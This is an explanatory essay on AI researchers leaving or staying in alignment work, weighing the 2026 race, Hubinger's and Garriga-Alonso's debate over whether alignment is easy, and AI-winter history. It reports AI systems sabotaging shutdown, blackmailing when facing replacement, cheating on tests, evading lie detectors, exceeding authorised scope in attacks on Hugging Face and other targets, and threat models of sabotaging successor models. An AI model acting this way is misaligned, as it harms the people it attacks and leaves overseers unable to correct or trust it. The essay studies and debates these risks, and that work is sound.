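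Sharma does warn in the letter that the world is in peril from AI, bioweapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises." He also wrote that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. Competition may have caused some of that pressure, but he did not say so, and he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society. He wanted to write, hoped to take a poetry degree and planned to do more coaching and community work. His view of the alternatives had changed, and nothing in the letter suggests he had become less confident in the research.

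His account is weak evidence against the claim that developers won't pay for safety. Anthropic used his team's defences, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later cited its aggressive filtering of biological material as a costly decision. But these defences protect against people misusing a model, and a company might be less willing to adopt alignment methods that made its models slower or less capable.

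### Coxon's argument

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He had spent three years training frontier models at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. His work made AI more capable, so if he thought that was dangerous, he could do some good simply by stopping, and his departure took nobody away from alignment research. An alignment researcher who followed his example would also be giving up whatever good their own work did.

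In seven posts on X, he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. He said that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they must get there first. He objected to the plan to "speedrun alignment", or solve it very quickly while the race continued, and argued that anyone attempting this should be extraordinarily confident that there was no better way. His argument is that solutions may come too late, and he adds that private companies should not be taking the gamble.

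His complaint about how companies treat safety was mostly a prediction. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared that pressure to race would force companies to oversee their models less carefully. The models were also becoming harder to monitor because they could detect when they were being tested. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had no financial reason to exaggerate the company's prospects, though he still had equity in OpenAI.

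Coxon was optimistic about coordination and did not think the race was unstoppable. He believed recent incidents had made agreements between American companies more feasible, although preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities. He ended by asking researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. A researcher could call for different conditions without resigning.

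His resignation also drew public attention, which the estimate of the value of staying leaves out because it counts only what someone does in their next job. According to paddo, his first post had 169 million views by 13 September, compared with 6 million for Leike's announcement in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's. A public departure might therefore do more good than years of research, but few people can count on that. Fortune (2026) noted that more senior and better-qualified people had said something similar at least four times since 2023. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought that Coxon had happened to speak when the public was unusually receptive, without knowing it.

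### What Hubinger conceded

Paddo thinks Coxon reached so many people because current employees of AI companies agreed with him. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes his reply, in which he wrote "Jacob is correct here" and said that people at Anthropic earnestly believe AI could kill all humans. He put the probability above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to solve it.

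He thought the risk from present models was low, but he worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He said this was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

Hubinger agreed with Coxon only in part. He conceded that the danger is large and that nobody at Anthropic has a plan that would deal with it. He did not accept that Anthropic is acting irresponsibly, and his remark that it is trying its best suggests he disagrees. He also did not call for a ban on improving capabilities. In the four-factor model, his concessions mean a high need and an uncertain chance of success, but they leave open whether Anthropic would use a solution if someone found one.

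Hubinger also did not explain why he was staying. His essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives his technical reasons for worry. Someone who finds them convincing might well want to keep working on the problem, but it would be a guess to say this was his motive. Coxon says Anthropic's staff feel they must build the technology because others would do it less responsibly, but this too is an outsider's account of Hubinger's reasons.

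Sam Marks, the Anthropic interpretability researcher who had argued for continuing some work on sparse autoencoders, also replied in a personal capacity. According to Nolan, he wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, and that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, which explains the companies' behaviour more than his own decision to work for one.

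Hubinger's and Marks's jobs may make Anthropic look more trustworthy, but they also made the two researchers' warnings more credible, since nobody could dismiss them as disgruntled former employees. Whether their presence at Anthropic misleads the public depends a lot on whether they can keep speaking this openly.

### Did anyone slow down in 2026?

The claim that developers will not make sacrifices for safety rests partly on the belief that no company can slow down without losing ground to competitors that keep going. The events of 2026 provide a rough test of that belief.

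In February, Anthropic weakened its own commitment to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The commitment was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for developing more powerful models. Semafor reported at the time that the new version would not require a pause if Anthropic lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nathan Calvin, a critic, later included the change in a list of complaints about the company, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The change closely fits Adler's account of the equilibrium, because Anthropic had been willing to pause even if its rivals did not, and then made its promise depend on how close they were.

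In July more than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan, they asked for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The number of signatures shows that the wish to slow down was fairly common inside the companies, but not that any company would act on it.

Companies did then stop some work. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails. OpenAI also paused parts of its frontier development, including some kinds of training for two weeks in August. The Associated Press reported in late September that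 OpenAI had paused training of its latest models again.

Competition does not make every pause impossible. OpenAI stopped valuable work in the middle of a race, even though no law required it to and it was preparing to go public. Companies have also held back individual models. Amodei, defending Anthropic against Calvin's criticisms, mentioned that the company had delayed its Mythos model.

But a short pause does little for someone who thinks solutions will come too late. Two weeks is just over 1% of three years, so if the chance of success is spread evenly over that time, the pause would raise it only from 0.03 to about 0.0304. The August pause also delayed the next step without cancelling it, since Nolan reported that OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August.

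Company leaders were more willing to ask for a general slowdown than to promise to slow down themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes executives and researchers urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. It also quotes Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, as saying that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

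Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But paddo points out that, in an essay published the day before, Amodei wrote that pacing AI development did not mean halting training or technical progress. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving capabilities might be necessary. The two men agree about much of the danger, but Amodei's proposal would give alignment researchers considerably less extra time than a ban would.

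The federal government was even less interested in stopping. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not, and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Coxon had told Axios that fear of China, like fear of OpenAI, sometimes seemed excessive and helped people justify continuing. If each country acts on its fear of the other, both may keep racing even though they would prefer to slow down.

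At the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence at the White House. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic commented afterwards that "you can't do safety from second place". Coxon had described the same reasoning three weeks earlier. It gives a company a reason to stop for a few weeks, but not for long enough to lose its lead.

These events suggest that developers will accept short, self-imposed delays after an alarming incident. They do not yet show that a company would choose to fall behind a rival for safety. The events of 2026 give researchers some reason to expect companies to adopt a safeguard that delays them by two weeks, but much less reason to expect them to adopt one that delays them by six months, unless it becomes compulsory for everyone.

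### Effort, and being ready for a slowdown

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, disagrees that people have little influence over the outcome. Transformer reported that he thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try", meaning that the danger from misaligned AI depends strongly on effort. He has written that this risk could fall to 7% if there were political will for international coordination and large investments in safety work.

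That figure includes much effort by other people, so it does not directly show what one more researcher can achieve. Suppose the field has 1,000 people, and doubling it would cut the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 25%. On average, each newcomer would reduce the risk by 0.005 percentage points, or 0.00005 on the scale used earlier, which is twice the imaginary researcher's contribution. But if most of the reduction in Greenblatt's scenario came from governments agreeing to slow down, just doubling the number of researchers would do less. Stuart Russell, who doubts that companies will make AI safe without regulation, could accept that effort matters and still expect too little effort to be made.

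Greenblatt does see room for more technical work. He told Transformer that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but that people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. If he is right, some of the disappointing progress is due to a lack of work rather than time, and an additional researcher might help more than one would expect given the race.

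Others have responded to the shortage of time by taking on more work. Dylan Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI in February 2026 to become its head of preparedness. He wrote that there was "a lot of work to do, and not much time to do it". In September Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and become safe, warned that most people could die. He said there was now a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and announced he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's non-profit, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). A faster race can make technical work more necessary while making it less likely to succeed, as discouraging experimental results can, so the value of staying may fall only a little.

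People who have put their hopes in slowing AI down also have a reason to continue technical work, because a slowdown is more useful if technical results are ready when it starts. Governments and companies would need tests to decide which systems were too dangerous to develop, ways to check that nobody was cheating, and a standard for deciding when it was safe to continue. OpenAI and Anthropic paused evaluations in the summer until they could add better monitoring and guardrails, so how soon they could safely resume depended on technical work. If nobody had known how to improve the monitoring, they would have had to choose between waiting indefinitely and resuming with the same risks.

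The chance of a slowdown can also change the decision to stay. If the race is certain to continue, the researcher has only three years and a 0.03 chance of success, which makes the other job better. Now suppose there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that restores the full ten years and the 0.1 chance of success. The average chance becomes 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.044, and the value of staying rises to 0.000011, slightly more than the other job, so the researcher should stay. Uptake might also rise, because companies under less pressure could accept a higher alignment tax.

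The possibility of a slowdown could instead be a reason to campaign for one, as MIRI decided to do. If very few people are working on policy and many are already doing technical research, one more campaigner may help more than one more researcher. Technical results could also shorten a slowdown if a company used a modest improvement in monitoring as an excuse to resume. Being ready for a slowdown is a much stronger reason to do some kinds of research than others. Tests and monitoring could be useful in a pause of a few months, but an agenda that needs fifteen years would benefit only from a much longer halt. A newcomer who needs a year to learn the field would miss a six-month pause unless they had started beforehand.

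## Leaving because alignment looks easier than expected

Unlike those who left over the race, who were mostly frightened of AI, some people have left because they became less frightened. They believe in alignment by default, the view that ordinary training and current safety methods will probably produce well-aligned systems. This belief makes more research seem less necessary, so by the earlier arithmetic it can reduce the value of staying as much as despair does.

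The clearest case is Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit the AI safety organisation FAR.AI in December 2025. According to his FAR.AI profile, he had worked on "understanding what learned optimizers want", meaning the goals of networks that have learned to plan. For example, he found that a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban represents its own moves about 50 steps ahead.

Garriga-Alonso once expected a much worse outcome. In an earlier statement for the Future of Life Institute, he wrote that a superhuman AI would clearly understand human values, but that nobody knew how to point to those values accurately and train the AI to pursue them. He thought humanity would probably lose control of its future if that stayed true through a few generations of AI systems building better ones. He later came to think that developers could get AI to act on the human values it understood.

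In November 2025, he posted *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* under the name agarriga. He was "fairly convinced", though not fully, that models were learning to do what their developers intend, and he invited readers to attack the weak points in his argument. He left FAR.AI the next month. According to Transformer, he saw "no point" in more speculative work because he thought current strategies would be enough.

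Early that December, FAR.AI had held a workshop for more than 300 researchers. Its report, *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), describes evidence that the most advanced models already deceive people and game their evaluations, and warns that defences lag behind capabilities. FAR.AI and Garriga-Alonso were looking at much the same models, so they differed mainly over how to interpret the models' failures.

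### Why he expects current methods to be enough

Garriga-Alonso's argument starts from pretraining, in which a model learns from human writing full of people's judgments about right and wrong. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing against itself, had no such source. He told Transformer that pretraining gives developers something that "understands human values fairly innately". Later training then only has to bring out a good character that the model can already represent. He cites "constitutional" methods, in which developers write down principles and the model uses them to judge its own answers. The idea sounded crazy to him at first, and he thinks it can work only because the model has already learned a detailed concept of goodness.

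He then argues that each aligned model can help people supervise the next, slightly more capable one. He compares this to mathematical induction, in which one proves a first case and then shows that every case implies the next. His first case is Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model he considers very strongly aligned. A new model is also less capable than its finished predecessor for most of its training, so developers can instil good values early and then only have to preserve them.

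He expects some steps to go badly, but he thinks AI developers can learn from failures, as engineers do when a bridge falls and they build the next one better. He doubts that any single model will get far enough ahead to take over before people can correct it, because new models are very expensive, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress between them has been smooth.

Much of his evidence comes from experiments that other people had cited as warnings. In one by the research organisation Apollo, an AI trading agent gets an illegal tip about a merger while its managers press it to make money. The agent trades on the tip and covers it up. Garriga-Alonso thought it had correctly guessed what its managers wanted. He also cited a finding that strongly worded instructions could raise the rate of this behaviour to almost 100% or lower it to almost 0%. This supports his claim that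 models follow intent. It is less reassuring when a user has bad intentions, though he did not think misuse was so serious a problem.

Garriga-Alonso was most struck by a result from Cundy and Gleave (2025), about which he wrote, "Surely it can't be this easy?!" They trained probes to detect lies from a model's activations, then used reinforcement learning to train the model on a reward based on the probes' outputs. Safety researchers have long warned against this, because the model might learn to fool the detector and go on lying. By his account, lies fell from 25% to 5%, even though the experimenters never updated the detector during training.

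It probably isn't quite that easy. One answer in twenty was still a lie, and he described the setting as one where the model could reasonably think its user wanted it to lie. Cundy and Gleave also found that models learned to evade the detector under some conditions, so the good result depended on how they set up the training. Still, after seeing the result, he said he had become much less worried about models exploiting large errors in their reward when the reward comes from a model's internals. In 2024 he had co-written a paper showing that a standard safeguard does not reliably prevent this kind of exploitation.

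He was fairly open about results that did not support his view. He had expected more capable models to resist jailbreaks better, but a FAR.AI study found that larger models were not consistently more robust without explicit safety training, a result he called "basically a wash".

### What readers found wrong with the evidence

Several LessWrong readers had found models less honest than he described. When one asked ChatGPT for quotations from a long PDF, it invented them, then invented more when the reader insisted on real ones. Garriga-Alonso repeated the experiment and found that the model could not read the scanned file and had not disclosed this. He attributed this to unreliability rather than deceit, but conceded that it was "a bit of an update" against his view. Another reader cited Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model cheated on 35% of impossible programming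 tasks even though the prompt asked it to report the problem instead.

Whether a model is unreliable or deceitful matters for his argument, because mistakes should become rarer as models improve, but skilled deception could become more common. The PDF case is hard to classify because the invented quotations were exactly what the user had hoped for, which is what one would expect from either a model trying to please or one that fills gaps with plausible text.

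Readers also asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to seek power and avoid shutdown. Garriga-Alonso replied that models know about this idea and reveal many other bad thoughts in their written reasoning, so people would have noticed if the models were drawn to it. His critics answered that a chess program does not steer towards good endgames until it plays well enough to recognise them. After going through experiments on shutdown, he conceded that Grok 4 had sabotaged its own shutdown almost every time in one test. He also agreed that blackmail by models facing replacement was "pretty bad", and wrote that if developers had to find and fix every such failure separately, then perhaps alignment was hard.

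Another objection applies even if the model is honest. A commenter who gave his view a more than 20% chance of being right imagined a model that sincerely wants to be kind but has a slightly different concept of kindness from ours. The two concepts might agree in every situation that people can test but differ once the model has the power to reshape the world. Conversations with today's models can't rule this out, because such a model would be telling the truth about its good intentions.

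Garriga-Alonso later edited the LessWrong version of the essay to say that a footnote defending insider trading "was naive, perhaps like the rest of the post". The edit retracts the footnote and expresses at most a half-serious doubt about the rest of the essay. The copy on his own newsletter still has the footnote without the edit.

### Hubinger's reply

The most detailed technical exchange took place under Evan Hubinger's essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Garriga-Alonso wrote there that people at Anthropic were doing a great job and should continue, while "the rest of us should go do something else". He added that if everybody quit, the field would be in terrible shape.

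Hubinger agreed with much of this. He thinks current models are quite well aligned, that the present level of investment is working, and that there is a reasonable chance each model will help align the next. He gave each of his own scenarios a less than 50% chance of leading to catastrophe. But he expects the problem to get substantially harder, and he doesn't accept that developers can always learn from their failures.

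His main worry is research sabotage. He agrees that one new model probably won't be able to take over the world, but companies will use it to design its successor. A misaligned model could make the successor loyal to the first model's goals instead of people's, and leave any takeover to later, more capable systems. The bridge comparison fails here because engineers can see that a bridge has fallen, while people might not notice successful sabotage until they depended on several generations of compromised models.

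Garriga-Alonso expects people to catch sabotage by reading models' written reasoning or using probes. Hubinger replied that some sabotage might need so little reasoning that a model would never write it down. Others in the discussion thought Hubinger was underrating the value of reading the reasoning, because a model that has to deceive several independent checks would need to reason about them. Hubinger also pointed out that developers who detect misalignment might have no way to fix it except to train against the detector, which could teach the model to hide its misalignment.

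They also disagreed about an experiment on "sandwiching", in which non-experts use an AI assistant they can't fully trust to answer questions that are too hard for them. People with the assistant did better than either people or the AI alone, and Garriga-Alonso took this as evidence that weaker overseers can get good work out of a stronger system. A critic thought the combination had worked because people and AI were good at different things, and someone who had run a follow-up study agreed. In one task, participants had five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words, while the assistant could read all of it. The people were better at comprehension and could spot when a passage didn't support the assistant's answer. That advantage disappears once the AI is better at everything, which is the case that worries Hubinger.

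### Does the gap between generations grow?

Induction works only if each step is about as manageable as the last. Hubinger argued that AI capabilities grow exponentially, so the gap between successive models keeps growing and it will become increasingly hard to use the older model to supervise the newer one. A researcher who had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, asked what units he was using.

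Whether the gaps between successive models grow depends on how they are measured. If the length of task that a model can complete doubles with each generation, from one hour to two, four and eight, the gaps grow from one hour to two and then four, but each gap is still one doubling.

The researcher preferred measures based on comparing models directly. Chess players and chatbots can both have Elo ratings, in which the chance that the stronger side wins depends only on the difference D between the ratings:

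P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, whether the ratings are 1,000 and 1,100 or 2,000 and 2,100. The researcher had the impression that chatbot ratings, like the Epoch index, had risen roughly in a straight line over time. Because companies now release models more often, the gap between consecutive models might even be shrinking. Growth in task length can also be read as steady progress. If a model completes one-hour tasks half the time, and someone splits a two-hour task into two such tasks, it should complete both about 25% of the time. A successor that handles tasks twice as long completes the whole task 50% of the time, and that difference is the same after every doubling. However, the researcher expected progress to speed up once AI did much of the research.

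Hubinger answered that people can't always split tasks this way, especially when the task is overseeing something smarter than themselves. He added that AI revenue has also grown exponentially, which suggests that the range of work AI can do is growing exponentially too. Garriga-Alonso sided with the researcher and compared intelligence to loudness, which people hear as rising in even steps each time the sound pressure multiplies by the same factor.

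Garriga-Alonso seems to have the better argument about past progress, since Hubinger's case depends on choosing hours or dollars as the unit. But none of these units measures how well a model can oversee its successor. A direct test would plant known faults in a stronger model's research, measure what share of them its predecessor finds, and repeat this over several generations. A steady rate would support Garriga-Alonso, while a falling rate would support Hubinger.

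Even a constant gap might not be safe enough. If each model has a 98% chance of passing on good values, the chance that ten handovers in a row succeed is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. At 90% per handover, it is only 35%. People could improve these odds by correcting failures, but only the ones they noticed.

Hubinger also reported from experience that Anthropic still relied extensively on direct human review to catch alignment problems. Garriga-Alonso said this was a fair point that should lower confidence in his view, though he had expected it. He plans for models to take over most of the checking, but at the end of 2025 this had not happened at Anthropic, the company whose work he admired most.

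### Optimists who stayed

Jan Leike of Anthropic shares much of Garriga-Alonso's reasoning. He told Transformer that developers can improve their safeguards incrementally as models improve. But he said alignment is "on easy mode" for now because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects many methods to fail once they are. "We have to actually keep doing the work to get it done," Leike said. Easier progress gives him a reason to continue, because work that is going well is more likely to succeed.

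*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* also combines optimism and urgency. Its author has become less worried over the past five years, largely because of how language models turned out, and guesses that alignment will take more effort than making steam engines safe but probably less than the Apollo programme. But the author also guesses that only 10–20% of the work is done and doubts that it will be finished in time. Geoffrey Irving, who chose to keep working on alignment after leaving the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he would spread his efforts over several approaches because no single one was very likely to work.

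Garriga-Alonso himself only partly left the field. His essay had listed other problems to work on, including factory farming, the welfare of digital minds and bioterrorism. He has since become an independent researcher and a mentor at MATS, the training fellowship. He writes in his project description there that alignment is solved "for models in the current paradigm" and that the threat is now "good old human conflict". He therefore wants to build coordination technology, which would let groups that distrust each other check what the others are doing. One project would make AI systems' outputs exactly reproducible, so that an inspector could confirm which model a data centre was running.

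But the same page describes unsolved alignment problems. He expects future models to keep learning after release, so testing them beforehand won't be enough, and he thinks the best reasons to doubt that alignment is solved concern models trained heavily to achieve results. He wants his fellows to try such training on a small scale and see what goes wrong. He left his job and is no longer confident that more speculative work is needed, but he is still pursuing what is, by any ordinary definition, alignment research on the problems his argument leaves open.

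### Dalrymple's revision

David Dalrymple made a larger numerical change, cutting his estimate of extinction risk from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. His estimate had fallen below 5% by the time of *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast later that year. For comparison, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported in September that leading researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher.

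He explained his reasons in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, a debate with Gabriel Alfour. He argued that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the best models went from merely mirroring human values to grasping what it means to be good. Until about 2012 he had believed that an AI superhuman in every kind of thinking would also be superhuman at morality. He abandoned that belief because of AlphaZero, a program with great strategic skill and no morals, and returned to it because of the new models. His earlier belief closely resembles the one Yudkowsky founded MIRI on and later rejected. In Vals and davidad's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he says he finds it unlikely that language models scaled up to superintelligence would kill everyone.

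Other people can't easily check this. His evidence comes largely from long philosophical conversations with each new model, and according to the podcast's notes, he called it "so empirical, as opposed to rigorous, that I can't even transfer the evidence". A model that had only learned to imitate wise people would probably do well in the same conversations.

Dalrymple still works on alignment, but he gave up leadership of Safeguarded AI, the programme he had started at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which Nora Ammann now runs. The plan there was to treat powerful AI "kind of like uranium", keeping it in a secure container and taking out only software or designs mathematically proven to meet a specification. His new agenda, which he calls Alignment with Awakening, aims to make the AI itself wise.

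Besides lowering his estimate of the danger, he had come to think the containment approach was less likely to succeed, which gave him a second reason to leave his job. In 2022 he said the approach would take five to ten years, which he now thinks is too late. It also depended on an international agreement that everyone with enough computing power would use AI safely. He no longer considers this feasible, because China is trying to make its own advanced chipmaking equipment and neither side has enough reason to slow down.

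His low figure is only for extinction. He told the podcast that there will be rogue AI and that it will probably be bad for a lot of people. He expects a large number of good AIs to form a coalition, use the old programme's proof tools to establish trust among themselves, and stop the rogue AI from causing a catastrophe.

### Critch's move to health technology

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Andrew Critch put the chance that humanity would not survive AI at 85%, although his career can look like that of another optimist who moved on. He began working on the control of AI in 2012, did research at MIRI in 2015 and 2016, and by 2024 was running a company that uses AI to collect patients' medical records and research their health questions.

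He divided this into two risks. He gave a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result. He gave a further 50% to "industrial dehumanization", in which people keep control at first but gradually automate the whole economy until it no longer needs or supports them. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he confirmed that the two do not overlap. On these estimates, if humanity avoids the first risk, it still has about a 77% chance (50/65) of dying out from the second.

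Critch moved because he thought many more people were now working on loss of control, while hardly anyone was working on the slower danger. His share of the progress on loss of control had fallen, although the need for that work had not. He also believed he was good at foreseeing problems five or more years ahead, and he expected to find healthcare rewarding even if humanity did not survive. He still spent one to one and a half days a week on the control problem.

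Optimism about alignment seems to have played very little part in Critch's decision. He thought regulation forbidding fully automated AI research was the main thing that could reduce the loss-of-control risk. One commenter, who thought near-term AI might be easy to oversee, believed Critch had reasoned similarly, but Critch does not say so in the post. Alignment by default would not remove his larger worry either, because an obedient AI would also obey people who don't mind if machines replace humanity. He estimated from conversations with colleagues that 1% to 10% of AI developers felt that way.

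He proposes strengthening industries that serve people, such as healthcare and farming, so that they have the money and influence to defend human interests. The plan is meant to address a danger that he thought alignment research would not. One later reader had never believed the plan would work and doubted that the post had persuaded anyone for the right reasons.

### What happened in 2026

Garriga-Alonso and Dalrymple formed their views before the incidents of 2026, which tested several of their claims. In March, Windows on Theory had already listed resistance to deliberate attacks among the problems nobody had fully solved.

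In July about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's investigation. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. The attack is hard to reconcile with the claim that models reliably do what their developers intend, and it resembles the cheating for reward that Garriga-Alonso thought each release was reducing. It also complicates Dalrymple's hope for a coalition of good AIs, since hundreds of agents cooperated without being good. The agents went far outside the hacking exercise they were given, but METR's finding does not suggest a hidden plan to take power.

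The incident is mixed evidence on whether developers can correct their mistakes. OpenAI found the cause, contained the agents and later paused some training. But by its own account, it worked out that its agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. A developer that learns about a failure after the victim does is not yet as well placed to correct it as an engineer who can see that a bridge has fallen.

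Anthropic's models also broke into three real organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly. A model that mistakes a real target for a practice one may be following its instructions, so these cases are weaker evidence of bad intentions. They still show that a well-intentioned model can do harm through such a mistake.

The UK's AI Security Institute compared two generations of OpenAI models in tests that The Next Web reported in September. In a simulation with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra carried out an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That goes against the expectation that more capable models will stick more closely to what people want. But the figures count completed attacks, so part of the increase may come from greater skill rather than greater willingness. The tests also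 didn't measure how often the public version, which has its safeguards on, would do the same.

OpenAI also reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that people can detect less of its misbehaviour by watching what it writes and does. This weakens one of Garriga-Alonso's main replies to his critics, that if models were scheming, people would see it in their written reasoning. Finding no scheming there is weaker evidence of alignment when the reasoning reveals less. Reduced monitorability makes it harder to tell a well-aligned model from one with bad goals, and harder to use one generation of models to check the next. It is not evidence that Astra has bad goals, since a well-aligned model could also be hard to read.

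In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. It is hard to call alignment solved for current models when a leading company can't get its newest one to respect the limits of a task. But the company noticed the fault before release and held the model back, as Garriga-Alonso said developers would. Holding a model back does not rule out Hubinger's scenario, because a company can withhold a model from customers and still use it to help build the next one.

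None of these events involved a superhuman system, so they don't show whether current methods would work on one. But they make it harder to justify leaving on the grounds that today's models are already well aligned. A successor to GPT-6.1 Astra that stayed within its limits, including in tests it did not recognise as tests, would partly restore that justification. It would be less convincing evidence if OpenAI had to relax the limits or accept a less capable model to achieve it.

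## Who left and who stayed during the AI winters

Nobody will know for years whether Garriga-Alonso was right to leave FAR.AI. The people who gave up on neural networks in the 1960s are easier to judge, because sixty years have passed. Progress stalled and most of them found other work, but the approach came back in the late 1980s, and today's language models are neural networks.

An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and interest in AI. Historians usually count two, one in the mid-1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. The term dates from 1984, when Roger Schank and other researchers who remembered the 1970s warned a conference of a chain reaction in which researchers would lose confidence, the press would follow, funders would cut budgets, and serious research would end. A winter can also prolong itself, because a smaller field produces fewer results and so attracts more criticism.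 The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) notes that AI was especially vulnerable to cuts because it relied heavily on public money, and that controversy about the subject affected both its funding and the aims of many research programmes.

Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, warns that AI insiders wrote most of the histories of the AI winters. This matters a lot for neural networks, whose supporters and opponents still disagreed twenty years later about what had happened.

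### The problem of training several layers

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Researchers train it by adjusting the strength, or weight, of each connection until the outputs are right, instead of writing rules for it. Frank Rosenblatt developed the most important early version, the perceptron, in a university laboratory with US Navy money, according to Communications of the ACM.

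The simplest such network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and one output unit. The unit fires if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and θ is a threshold. If both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the unit fires only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". But no choice of numbers makes it compute "exclusive or", which means firing when exactly one input is 1. The unit must stay silent when both inputs are 0, so θ can't be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so each weight has to be greater than θ. The two weights together are then also greater than θ, and the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are 1.

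An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. If it fires only when both inputs are 1, and its firing strongly suppresses the output unit, the network gets all four cases right. A person can choose these few weights by hand, but a large network needs an automatic rule for setting them. Rosenblatt had one for a single layer of adjustable weights, and had shown that a perceptron would learn, in a finite number of steps, any classification it could represent. With two adjustable layers, researchers could see that the output was wrong, but not which middle units had caused the error or what their outputs should have been.

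They knew about this difficulty early on. J. K. Hawkins explained it in a 1961 review, using the same "exclusive or" example. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with many of the participants, shows that Rosenblatt himself published a list of fifteen unsolved problems in 1962, including how to train several layers. He was more worried about getting a perceptron to separate a figure from its background, or to recognise relations between objects.

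### Widrow's move to adaptive filters

Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer at Stanford, had invented another training rule with his colleague Marcian Hoff in 1959. It is called LMS, for "least mean squares". For a unit with inputs x, weights w and desired output d, one calculates the error e = d − w·x and changes the weights a little:

w ← w + μex

Here μ is a small number that sets the size of the step. Weights on large inputs change most because those inputs have the most influence on the output. Widrow used the rule to train ADALINE, a single artificial neuron the size of a shoebox. In a 1963 film, he used ADALINE and its successors to transcribe speech and forecast rain, according to Stanford Magazine's *trailblazer of computers that learn*.

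Widrow's group then tried to train two layers. One procedure corrected a wrong answer by changing as few first-layer units as possible, and adjusted the second layer only if that failed. It worked in small experiments, including one with three units in the first layer and one in the second, but the group had no guarantee like the one for a single layer. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". He thought this was the main reason he stopped working on neural networks.

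Meanwhile, the LMS rule was doing well elsewhere. When Widrow applied it to signals from an antenna, the antenna learned to become less sensitive in the direction of any interference. This took only one unit without a threshold, so Widrow didn't have to train several layers, and he could prove mathematically that the method worked. Engineers at Bell Laboratories used similar adaptive filters to send data faster over telephone lines and to cancel echoes on long-distance calls.

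Widrow had come to think success was less likely just as his alternatives improved. He told Olazaran that he was happy with one line of work and frustrated with the other, so the choice was obvious. He also kept using his best idea in the new work, so he probably avoided most of what researchers usually lose by changing direction.

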